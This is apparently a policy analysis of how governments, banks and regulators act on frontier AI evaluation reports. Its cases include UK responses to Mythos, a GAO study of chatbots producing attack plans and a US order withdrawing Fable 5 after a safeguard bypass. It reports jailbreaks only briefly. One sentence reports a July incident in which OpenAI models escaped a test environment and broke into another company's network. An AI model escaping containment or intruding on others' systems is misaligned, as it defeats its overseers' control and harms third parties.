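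Financial authorities responded next. By 17 April the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, had said that Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that the Bank's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together the authorities and major financial firms, met on 22 April to discuss Mythos and concluded that the industry was "prepared". The next day the Bank's board discussed the cost of reducing the risk and asked for further updates, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Court of Directors* (2026).

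On 15 May, 38 days after Anthropic's announcement, the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement. They told firms to ensure their boards understand frontier AI, to fix more vulnerabilities and fix them faster, to track outside suppliers' software, and to consider whether they have suitable insurance. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) adds that Anthropic had by then agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

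Regulators were already paying attention to Mythos when AISI published its test. The Americans and Canadians had acted, and by 10 April newspapers were reporting that the Bank of England planned to call financial firms together. The test let ministers cite someone other than the company selling the model when they warned businesses. Other regulators could cite it too. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, linked to AISI's evaluation alongside the ministers' letter when she wrote to operators of essential services about frontier AI.

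The financial authorities wrote that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and scale and lower cost, a broader claim than AISI's conclusion, which was limited to small, weakly defended networks. The main text of the joint statement mentions neither AISI nor Mythos, so a bank's board could not trace the claim to a test from that text. The authorities may have had other evidence, including from newer models, because five weeks had passed.

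The action the authorities asked for was also modest. According to a note at the end, the statement introduces no new expectations and only brings together existing ones. It was easy to issue because the authorities could use rules, guidance and an industry group they already had. Harder steps moved more slowly. In April a committee of MPs criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the rules for critical suppliers to the financial system before the end of 2026. A critic quoted in Insurance Journal complained of "apparent inertia".

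Banks had different options. JPMorgan had access to Mythos from the start and could use it to search for its own weaknesses. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon gained access later, but eurozone banks still had none on 8 May, according to S&P Global (2026). The Dutch bank ING said it was working with suppliers that did have access and fixing known flaws faster. Some bankers saw little new in the announcement. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's finance chief, acknowledged that the latest models seemed much more capable but described them as part of a continuum the bank had long been dealing with. The chief executive of Bank of New York Mellon called Mythos an "entirely predictable evolution". Executives have reason to sound calm on an earnings call, so these remarks are weak evidence of how much their banks changed.

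### A report that a senator asked for

The GAO report's main reader, Senator Maggie Hassan, had asked the auditors to find out how people could misuse commercial AI tools, so the question matched her concerns from the beginning. GAO dated *Artificial Intelligence* 16 October and released it publicly on 18 November. Hassan is due to become chair of the Senate's homeland security committee in January 2027, so the release came as she was planning her agenda, and she will be able to hold the hearing she announced. She told reporters, "We need to act now," according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*.

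GAO also expressed the platforms' effect as time saved, a measure any legislator would understand. It acknowledged that much of the information was already on the internet, but said the platforms had produced plans in hours that could otherwise have taken weeks or months.

The report came late for the companies. GAO had run its tests in the spring, and all four companies replied that their products had improved since then. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI reviewed GAO's requests with its newer GPT-6 Astra and said the model refused the prompts behind the three answers that had broken OpenAI's policies. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports a second objection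 from Anthropic, that GAO had not measured what its investigators could have done without a model and so could not determine how much the model had helped.

That objection is sound, and it matches Wei's call for a link between a score and a risk. GAO's comparison of hours with weeks or months is an estimate, made without a second group of investigators. A legislator deciding whether to require more testing may not need a second group, but one deciding whether to ban a kind of product would need to know how much more dangerous it makes an attacker.

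The report contains no recommendations. GAO usually tells federal agencies how to fix a problem, but here it had examined private products. When asked what should happen next, Kevin Walsh, GAO's spokesman on the report, called that "almost a society or a civilization question". Hassan is considering a requirement for more rigorous safety testing, but Congress would have to pass it. The British authorities, by contrast, did not need a vote to tell banks to update their software.

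### When officials adopt what their own trials show

Researchers have measured how much the ease of acting matters compared with the strength of the evidence, though in cases much simpler than AI. DellaVigna and colleagues followed up 73 randomised trials run by the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office, a "nudge unit" that helps governments test small changes in how they communicate. The office ran the trials with 67 departments in 30 US cities between 2015 and 2019. Department staff helped design the trials, the office tried to test only changes the city could plausibly keep, and most changes cost very little.

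Over the year starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every department whether it had used the tested version after the trial. The departments had used it in 27% of cases. Adoption barely depended on whether the trial had found that the change worked.

| How the trials differed | Adoption in the first group | Adoption in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect negative, or positive and statistically significant | 25% | 30% |
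| Effect in the smallest third, or in the largest third | 17% | 38% |
| Smaller city, or larger city | 22% | 32% |
| Staff contact had left the job, or was still in it | 19% | 33% |
| City had sent no similar communication before, or already sent one | 12% | 67% |

Departments adopted 25% of the changes that had a positive but statistically uncertain effect, the same share as for changes that had apparently made things worse. Adoption rates differed much more between existing and new communications. Departments adopted the new version in 14 of the 21 trials that altered a letter or email they already sent, but kept the new communication in only 6 of the 52 trials that introduced one. Academics and nudge-unit staff predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55.

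DellaVigna and colleagues think the cause is organisational inertia. A department with an existing letter has staff and a routine for sending it, so adopting a better version only means changing the words. A department without one has to set up the process again, and most of those that didn't adopt the new communication sent nothing. The gap in adoption was just as large for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, and it persisted when the researchers compared trials within the same city. Asked what would help most, officials ranked priority from their leaders first and stronger evidence among the least useful. Cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had from adopting every change that worked.

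The trials were not randomly assigned to old or new letters, and departments that already sent a letter may have cared more about the problem. Evidence may still have influenced adoption. The most effective third of changes had more than twice the adoption rate of the least effective third, and with about 24 trials in each group, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

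*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in Brazil that did assign information at random. Working with a national association of municipalities at a convention for mayors, the researchers randomly selected 881 of 1,818 municipalities and invited their mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. They surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later to find out which municipalities were sending such letters.

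About 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group were sending reminders, and attending the session raised that probability by 10 percentage points. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended, so if the session changed nothing for the others, an invitation raised the probability by about 4 points (37.9% of 10).

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested which studies 764 municipal officials found persuasive. They asked the officials how effective they expected programmes for young children to be, then let them bid for the results of a real trial. On average, officials bid the equivalent of about $36 from a budget the researchers gave them. They bid more for studies with larger samples and changed their estimates more after reading them, but whether a study came from a rich or a poor country made no difference. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

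The two studies seem to disagree about whether evidence matters because they looked at different stages. Many Brazilian mayors did not know that the letters worked, and hearing the evidence persuaded some of them to act. The American departments already had their own results, so a lack of information wasn't holding them back. The Brazilian data also partly fit the American finding about routines. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed those data and estimated that the information persuaded more officials in places that already sent some communication, although they note that another model could explain the same pattern.

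Hjort and colleagues note that a recommendation from the same people, with no research behind it, might have worked just as well, a possibility directly relevant to evaluation reports. The session might also have just reminded mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem. In that case, we would expect some mayors to adopt other tax policies too, but the researchers found no such effect for financial incentives to pay.

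For AI evaluators, both studies suggest that a result is more likely to change something if it fits into a routine the reader already has. A bank patches software every month, a hospital has a form for approving suppliers, and a developer reviews a model before release. An evaluator might gain more from learning when these routines happen than from running another hundred attempts at a task. However, strong evidence probably matters more for AI evaluations than it did in the American cities, where no company lost money when a city rewrote a letter. When an evaluation suggests delaying a model worth billions of dollars, the developer will contest every weakness in the evidence.

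### Does ignoring reports become a habit?

Many evaluation reports come with no routine for acting on them, and Leicht thinks inaction seems more normal each time a model is released despite worrying results. Leicht wrote this when OpenAI's o1 model was new and no jurisdiction required a model to pass a test before release. On this view, more evaluations could even make things worse, because each one without consequences gives people another reason to disregard the next.

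Leicht sees a dilemma for evaluators. If the results show that current models are seriously dangerous, evaluators should be demanding that companies stop, and most are not. If the results only indicate where the technology is heading, the dramatic publicity is exaggerated, and evaluators will lose credibility they will need later. Leicht believes the second is true. The dilemma is slightly too simple, because a result can also justify a small precaution now without justifying a halt, as with AISI's advice on software updates.

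The evidence for habituation is thin. The Belfer Center's finding that 86% of significant-risk findings had no visible company response shows that inaction is common, but not that past inaction causes more of it. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same readers over several years and see whether they responded less and less to findings of similar seriousness.

Officials in several countries reacted to Mythos within days, even after years of alarming reports. They may have responded as much to Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as to what the model could do, because that decision gave the announcement the consequence that Leicht says is usually missing. The episode is therefore compatible with habituation, though it shows at least that any habit of ignoring such reports is easy to break when a developer changes its own behaviour.

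Leicht wants each evaluation to include a recommendation about release and to state whether its result concerns the present model or the trend. Checking later who had raised a false alarm would be hard, because nothing happens after a successful warning either. If banks fix their software and no attack follows, critics can call the warning hype and supporters can credit the repairs. Settling the question would require knowing whether attackers tried and failed.

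Another objection is that evaluators lack the mandate to make such recommendations, and Leicht concedes that it has some force. Government evaluators seem to agree. GAO made no recommendations about private companies' products, and in its evaluation of Mythos, AISI told organisations how to protect themselves but did not tell Anthropic whether to release the model. The Brazilian experiment strengthens the objection. If officials might follow a trusted source's recommendation without looking at the evidence, that source has considerable power.

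Leicht suggests that someone other than the evaluator could make the recommendation, perhaps a neutral body that combines several results. Evaluators could also make conditional statements, which fits Wei's advice to refer to thresholds. For example, an evaluator could report that a model has crossed a threshold in the developer's own safety framework, and that the framework therefore requires certain safeguards. The evaluator doesn't have to judge what risk is acceptable, because the developer has already done so. This works only if the framework defines the threshold precisely enough for an outsider to apply it. The developer also remains free to change the threshold.

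## Legitimacy: who may test, publish and decide

An evaluator who advises against releasing a model may be right about the danger and still be told that the decision belongs to someone else. This objection concerns legitimacy, the perceived fairness of the process. Readers judge legitimacy by who took part, who chose the questions, who could stop publication and who benefits from the answer.

### A sound test from the wrong body

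In 2025 the centre now called CAISSI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. In the same announcement the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

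A Brazilian official deciding whether government offices may use DeepSeek might find the report credible if staff repeated the jailbreak test and got the same figures. The official might still think that a department whose mission is to help American companies grow should not be grading their Chinese rival. American officials chose the benchmarks and the models to compare, decided when to publish, and presented the result as a reason to avoid foreign products. Repeating the test would not answer that complaint. It might help if a body that neither the United States nor China controlled chose the questions.

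The president's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which gave the centre a clear mandate from its own government, but the Brazilian official has no reason to defer to that mandate. AISI, by contrast, has no direct regulatory powers, yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as feeding into British regulation and apparently having more influence across government than CAISI does in Washington.

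### Who controls what CAISSI publishes

The executive order that set up voluntary pre-release testing in June 2026 also gave security agencies control over the tests and over who sees the results. According to a letter from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA are to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and set the threshold above which the order covers a model. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments.

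Within days, administration officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. That account comes from unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials resented the move because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI already did. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISSI's power.

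In April the White House removed CAISSI's new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would submit new models for testing, then deleted the details from its website within a week without explanation, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

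Publishing has not stopped entirely. Under its old name, the centre published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026), which it had completed on 8 July. Later that month it worked with the British institute on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on CAISSI's draft guidance for measuring uplift.

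A government that publishes the weaknesses of foreign models but not domestic ones can appear to be protecting its own industry. But American officials might be trying to keep attackers from learning about flaws in models that American companies rely on. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, thinks even the Chinese results have become narrower. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) cited reporting that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer include findings on propaganda and censorship, although under the AI Action Plan it is supposed to publish such findings as appropriate.

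Officials can also delay a report without meaning to hide it. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISSI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry, which it has largely trusted to police itself. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter to justify secrecy, and that this sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. None of the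 critics points to a finding that has been changed.

Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI the prominence and perhaps the money it needs. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a government loan raises its funds to about $15 million for 2026, while AISI has almost six times as much and more than three times the staff. Independence hasn't brought CAISI much influence either. Transformer reports that, days before the government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June, the centre seems to have tested the model, and that its evaluations had little effect on the decision.

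AISI's experience suggests that an evaluator can be close to political leaders without losing its legitimacy. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it has kept publishing, including results that embarrassed developers. Control over publication probably matters more. CAISI could gain a hearing in the White House and still lose the confidence of everyone else, who would see only what the White House chose to release. GAO, which works for Congress, published the unflattering results of its covert tests of American platforms.

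The new testing framework has also been kept secret. Semafor reported in September that only a few people had seen it, that officials had generally left smaller and open-source AI companies out of the discussions, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it. In a letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, including Americans for Prosperity on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left, asked the administration to publish the framework. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

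The coalition accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts. Keeping the test questions secret would make sense, because a developer could train a model on published questions and attackers might learn from them. That reasoning applies less clearly to how officials choose which models to test, or to what happens after a model does badly.

### Whether Britain may test American models first

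AISI routinely tested Anthropic's models before release until Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic declined to submit it, although American bodies had access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna. According to Politico's sources, the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published its story.

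A senior American official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which seems to contradict the official unless the policy only requires the Americans to test first and they finished early enough for AISI to test Astra before its release.

The order of testing can determine whether AISI tests a model before its release. If American agencies use most of the 30 days that the executive order allows and the company then releases the model, AISI will not have time to run even its automated tests beforehand.

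The two governments disagree about who has a claim to take part. The American position gives priority to the country where the company is based. AISI replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders", and British banks and hospitals would suffer from an attack that used an American model. By Cash and colleagues' definition, a fair process has to take them into account. Britain therefore has a reasonable claim to early testing, but it cannot enforce that claim because AISI's access has always depended on developers' goodwill.

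The American preference also reduces credibility. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported faults privately, but on the published record, the request sidelined the tester that had found the vulnerabilities.

### Evaluators and the people who lobby for evaluation

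Evaluators outside government face a different suspicion, that of financial self-interest. Leicht observes that many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with supposedly independent policy groups that want governments to require evaluations, so those groups are in effect campaigning for the evaluators' income. Leicht's main example is Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety leader in California who helped draft the vetoed bill SB 1047 while he was involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. The conflict was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it hurt the bill's supporters politically.

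Shared funding is weak evidence that anyone's results are wrong. A donor who believes that AI is dangerous will naturally pay both for tests and for campaigns to require them, and in the early years few customers would have paid for tests of dangers that had not yet appeared. But people who already oppose regulation can use the connection against the tests without examining any of them. Leicht gives no figures for how much of the field depends on the same money, so it is hard to say how widely the charge applies.

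Similar ties exist in journalism about the subject. A Transformer article arguing for a stronger CAISSI states that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder. It also quotes an expert who borrows an idea from that funder's head of public policy. Disclosing such ties lets readers take them into account, but Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports seldom do so.

Leicht proposes separating the work of testing from the decision to require it. Evaluators would become ordinary businesses with weaker ties to the AI safety movement. Organisations with no stake in the evaluation industry, such as government institutes and civil society groups, would hire them and decide what they should test.

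Gray Swan was already a business, however, so being one did not prevent the conflict. The problem was that one person stood on both sides, and a rule against that would be cheap and easy to enforce. Money is more difficult. Leicht acknowledges that the commercial market supports only a narrow range of tests, which means that governments or donors would still have to pay for the rest. If the government pays, it may also decide what the public sees, as the Commerce Department's critics can now point out. (Developers could pay too, which creates a conflict of its own.)

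Evaluators are also linked to interested parties through their staff. CAISSI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Burns came from Anthropic. Some officials thought Burns lost the job because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. Few people know how to test a frontier model unless they have worked with people who build them, so a government institute that refused to hire from developers would run worse tests, even if it might look fairer.

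A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, comes fairly close to Leicht's separation. CAISSI would license and oversee private auditors. Developers would have to use one but would not have to follow its recommendations. The sponsors have not introduced the bill, and according to Transformer it has almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

### The evidence behind the June 2026 withdrawal

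In its order of 12 June against Anthropic, the Commerce Department acted within about a day on a finding that the public couldn't read. This is hard to explain if people ignore information they think comes from an unfair process.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which draws on several newspapers' accounts, reports that Amazon raised its concerns with senior officials on Thursday, 11 June. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used the same method, but nobody has explained why. Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned this suspicion.

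Accounts of the next day differ. Administration officials said they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A person familiar with Anthropic's position said the company suddenly had 90 minutes to withdraw it, with no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the talks began as a discussion of safeguards and ended in an ultimatum.

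Lutnick's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. But the government had not published its evidence and, according to Anthropic, had given it to the company only verbally.

Anthropic sent the paper to an outside reviewer, Katie Moussouris, who read it. She runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the model had done the ordinary repair work that defenders need, and that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the order, but Moussouris acknowledged that the colleagues who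 signed had not yet read the paper. Her opinion was therefore better informed than theirs, though not neutral, since Anthropic picked her. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signatories argued that other models could reproduce the results. The order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which had similar abilities.

On 3 August five Democratic senators sent the administration a long list of questions (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised a different objection, criticising the government for vetting which organisations could use the newest models (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*).

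| Critic | What they disputed | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | That a narrow bypass justified a recall, and that the process was fair | That the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear law |
| Security experts | That the finding revealed any unusual or dangerous ability | That models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws |
| Five senators | The secrecy, and the lack of predictable standards | That the security concern may have been real |
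| Sam Altman | The government "picking the customers" | That extensive safety testing may be a good idea |

The security experts mainly challenged credibility. The senators' letter is the clearest example of an objection based on legitimacy alone, because they allowed that officials might have been right about the danger. They also didn't oppose intervention in general. In the same letter, they cited a July incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network, as a reason for the government not to be passive.

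One of the five, Mark Warner, had gone further in June, when he pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and questioned whether "objective national security concerns" had motivated the order. Readers who share his doubts will distrust the finding as well as the process.

### Acting on a report and getting others to accept the decision

Defenders of Cash and colleagues' framework can point out that legitimacy depends on the reader. The officials who made the June decision had no reason to think Amazon's research unfair to them, and they may have requested it. On this view the case fits the framework, because the people who acted were satisfied. But the framework then gives little guidance on whether the objections of Anthropic, its customers or the senators matter. Those objections did not prevent the order, because the officials had legal power to act without anyone else's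 agreement. Canada's inshore fishermen were in the same position when officials used stock assessments that the fishermen considered unfair.

When the person using a report can't compel anyone, legitimacy matters earlier. AISI needs developers to hand over their models, and an official in another country can disregard CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American products. The British financial authorities that responded to Mythos in the spring mostly relied on banks to take sensible advice.

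A plausible alternative is that an action that lacks legitimacy can go ahead but is less likely to last. The order seems to fit. The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. However, nobody has shown that officials backed down because the process looked unfair, and several other things could have ended the order. Security experts had attacked the evidence, and the shutdown affected a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The five senators' letter can't have contributed, because it came a month after the controls were lifted.

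Some of the government's gains also outlasted the order. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request. This suggests that government action can have some lasting effect without legitimacy.

The senators expect the harm to come later. They argue that customers and allied governments will avoid depending on American models if Washington can switch them off without notice, and that some will choose Chinese ones. As evidence, they cite a Chinese AI company's share price, which roughly doubled after the order. Investors would probably have bought those shares after any sudden withdrawal of a leading competitor, however fair the process, so the rise is weak evidence about legitimacy. Contracts that customers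 moved elsewhere because they feared another order would be better evidence.

Anthropic said it would support a power to block releases under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But a company can easily endorse a law that does not exist yet, and Anthropic might still have fought a well-documented order that harmed it as much as the June order did. Researchers would need to compare the June order with one that rested on equally disputed evidence but came with published standards and a right of appeal to learn how much fairness matters, and the United States has not yet issued such an order.

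The senators asked the administration to describe such a process, including notice, a chance for companies to present technical evidence, deadlines, and reconsideration or appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates unacceptable risk. A government that believes foreign spies are already exploiting a flaw can't wait for all of this, and the senators allowed for emergency action. But an emergency only justifies acting first and giving reasons afterward. The administration could have issued its order on 12 June and, once the models were offline, published its evidence or shown it to Congress in a classified annex. Seven weeks later, the senators were still asking what standards it had used.

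## Developers who evaluate their own systems

The finding behind the June order against Anthropic came from researchers at Amazon, but most of the published evidence about a frontier model usually comes from the company that built it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traced the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, a little over two per system card.

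The same outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help evaluate. The evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is more concentrated than chance would produce. The study relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some payments. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark the same weight as weeks of expert red-teaming, so developers' share of the most important testing could be higher or lower than 68%.

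A developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, even if its staff are scrupulous. A finding of serious danger can delay a release, lead to safeguards that annoy customers, or attract a regulator's attention, while a reassuring result does the company no harm in the short run.

### Where self-interest can enter

Frontier companies largely control what gets tested, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Self-interest can affect each of these decisions even if no one lies.

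Developers who evaluate their own systems choose which tests to run and how hard they are. Reuel, Goswami and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that evaluations of general ability are common, while assessments of bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices remain uneven. Some of these subjects are hard to measure, but a company also has little reason to look for problems that nobody has asked it about. If a test is so hard that every model fails it, the developer can call its model safe even though the model might help someone with a simpler attack.

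Drawing out a model's full ability takes skilled staff and computing time, and a high score may oblige the developer to spend more on safeguards. Ordinary checking habits can then bias the result. Suppose a model's ability lies exactly at a threshold, so each run is equally likely to land above or below it. A team that accepts a reassuring run, but repeats a worrying one in case something went wrong and goes by the second run, has a 25% chance of reporting that the model crossed the threshold. If it always went by the first run, the chance would be 50%.

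The developer also decides which results to publish. It can test a model before adding safeguards, which shows what someone who stole the model or got round its refusals could do. It can also test afterwards, which shows roughly what an ordinary user will get. Either result can mislead on its own. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper, examined leading developers' safety disclosures and found that the developers rarely evaluated both versions. The results they did report were often too vague to inform policy. Proposed reporting standards would help with vagueness, but officials can't learn what a thief could do with the model from a test of the safeguarded version, however well documented.

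Developers can also choose how to word a result. A team that finds no effect in an uplift study of 20 people can write that the model gives no significant help to attackers, or that the study was too small to detect moderate help, and both statements may be true. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld a negative finding.

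Leading developers leave about two months on average between model releases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An evaluator who finds a problem a week before launch has to persuade colleagues to disappoint customers, whereas a problem found six weeks earlier is simply added to the list of repairs. Developers have also given outside evaluators very little time to test. A system card published on the day of release comes too late for officials to influence the decision to release.

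Self-interest can also push developers towards dramatic findings, which advertise a model's power and give legislators a reason to pass rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. In a June 2026 survey reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of American adults thought the industry's own proposals for regulation were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

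The most flattering account of a new model is that it is extremely powerful and that the company has it under control, so a reader can't correct for bias by assuming that the truth is always worse than the developer admits. The claim about control deserves more suspicion, because outsiders can often test a model's abilities once it is on sale but can seldom see how well the company's internal safeguards work.

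### What the public wants and what doctors believe

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey of Americans in which 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% chose the government, and 37% chose each company to test its own systems. The figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could choose several testers, and some evidently wanted both companies and outsiders to test.

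In the Verasight survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 89% wanted a law requiring companies to publish their safety results. Those questions seem to have offered no "not sure" answer, and leaving that option out tends to raise agreement. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to decide whether a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The survey took place on 18 and 19 June, while the Commerce Department's order was keeping Anthropic's newest models offline.

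These polls surveyed the public, not the officials, executives and regulators who read evaluation reports. A legislator can infer from them that a law requiring outside review would be popular, but they do not show whether regulators believe a developer's report less than an outsider's, or act on it less often. American officials apparently relied on the developer's own claims when they called in the heads of the largest banks over Mythos in April.

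Experiments with doctors are more relevant, because doctors routinely base decisions on trials that the seller has paid for. In the best-known one, published in 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues approached 503 internists, and 269 took part. The researchers wrote 27 summaries of invented trials, one for each combination of three imaginary drugs, three levels of rigour and three statements about funding. Some summaries named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government funder, some named a large drug company with which the lead author had financial ties, and the rest mentioned no funder.

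According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for practitioners, the doctors had more confidence in trials with stronger methods and were more willing to prescribe the drugs. Company funding lowered their confidence and willingness to prescribe, and made them rate the methods as less rigorous, whether the trial was strong or weak. They trusted NIH-funded trials most. A company could therefore increase doctors' confidence by running a better trial, but they still trusted it less than an equally rigorous trial funded by the government.

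*Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest* describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Readers of the medical journal *BMJ* received an article on treating shingles. In one version the authors were employees of a fictional drug company, and in the other they were clinicians with no conflicts of interest to declare. Readers found the first version less valid and less believable.

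Two later trials found little or no effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a 2014 trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure greatly affected their confidence in a study's conclusions. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists one of four versions of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug, and 395 completed the survey. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated its credibility at 4.64 when it disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet the same psychiatrists agreed strongly (8.0 out of 10) that a drug company can influence a study's results.

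The type of disclosure might explain some of the difference. Kesselheim and colleagues named real companies and tied the lead author to them, while the Dutch version used a fictional company and gave the financial tie to the second author. A system card's disclosure is conspicuous, like Kesselheim's, because the developer's name is on the front. Officials might therefore be expected to discount its findings, though none of these experiments involved officials or AI. The Dutch study also found that psychiatrists who had recently had a visit from a drug company representative rated the trial 0.63 points more credible. The visits may not have caused this, but officials who meet developers every week may have reason to check their own reactions.

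### Auditors whom the polluter no longer paid

Readers' suspicion matters less if the reports are accurate. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested how much the accuracy of audit reports depends on who pays the auditor. Since 1996 the state has required an annual audit of heavily polluting plants, in which a private auditor visits three times, measures pollution and sends a report to the regulator. The safeguards appeared strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports.

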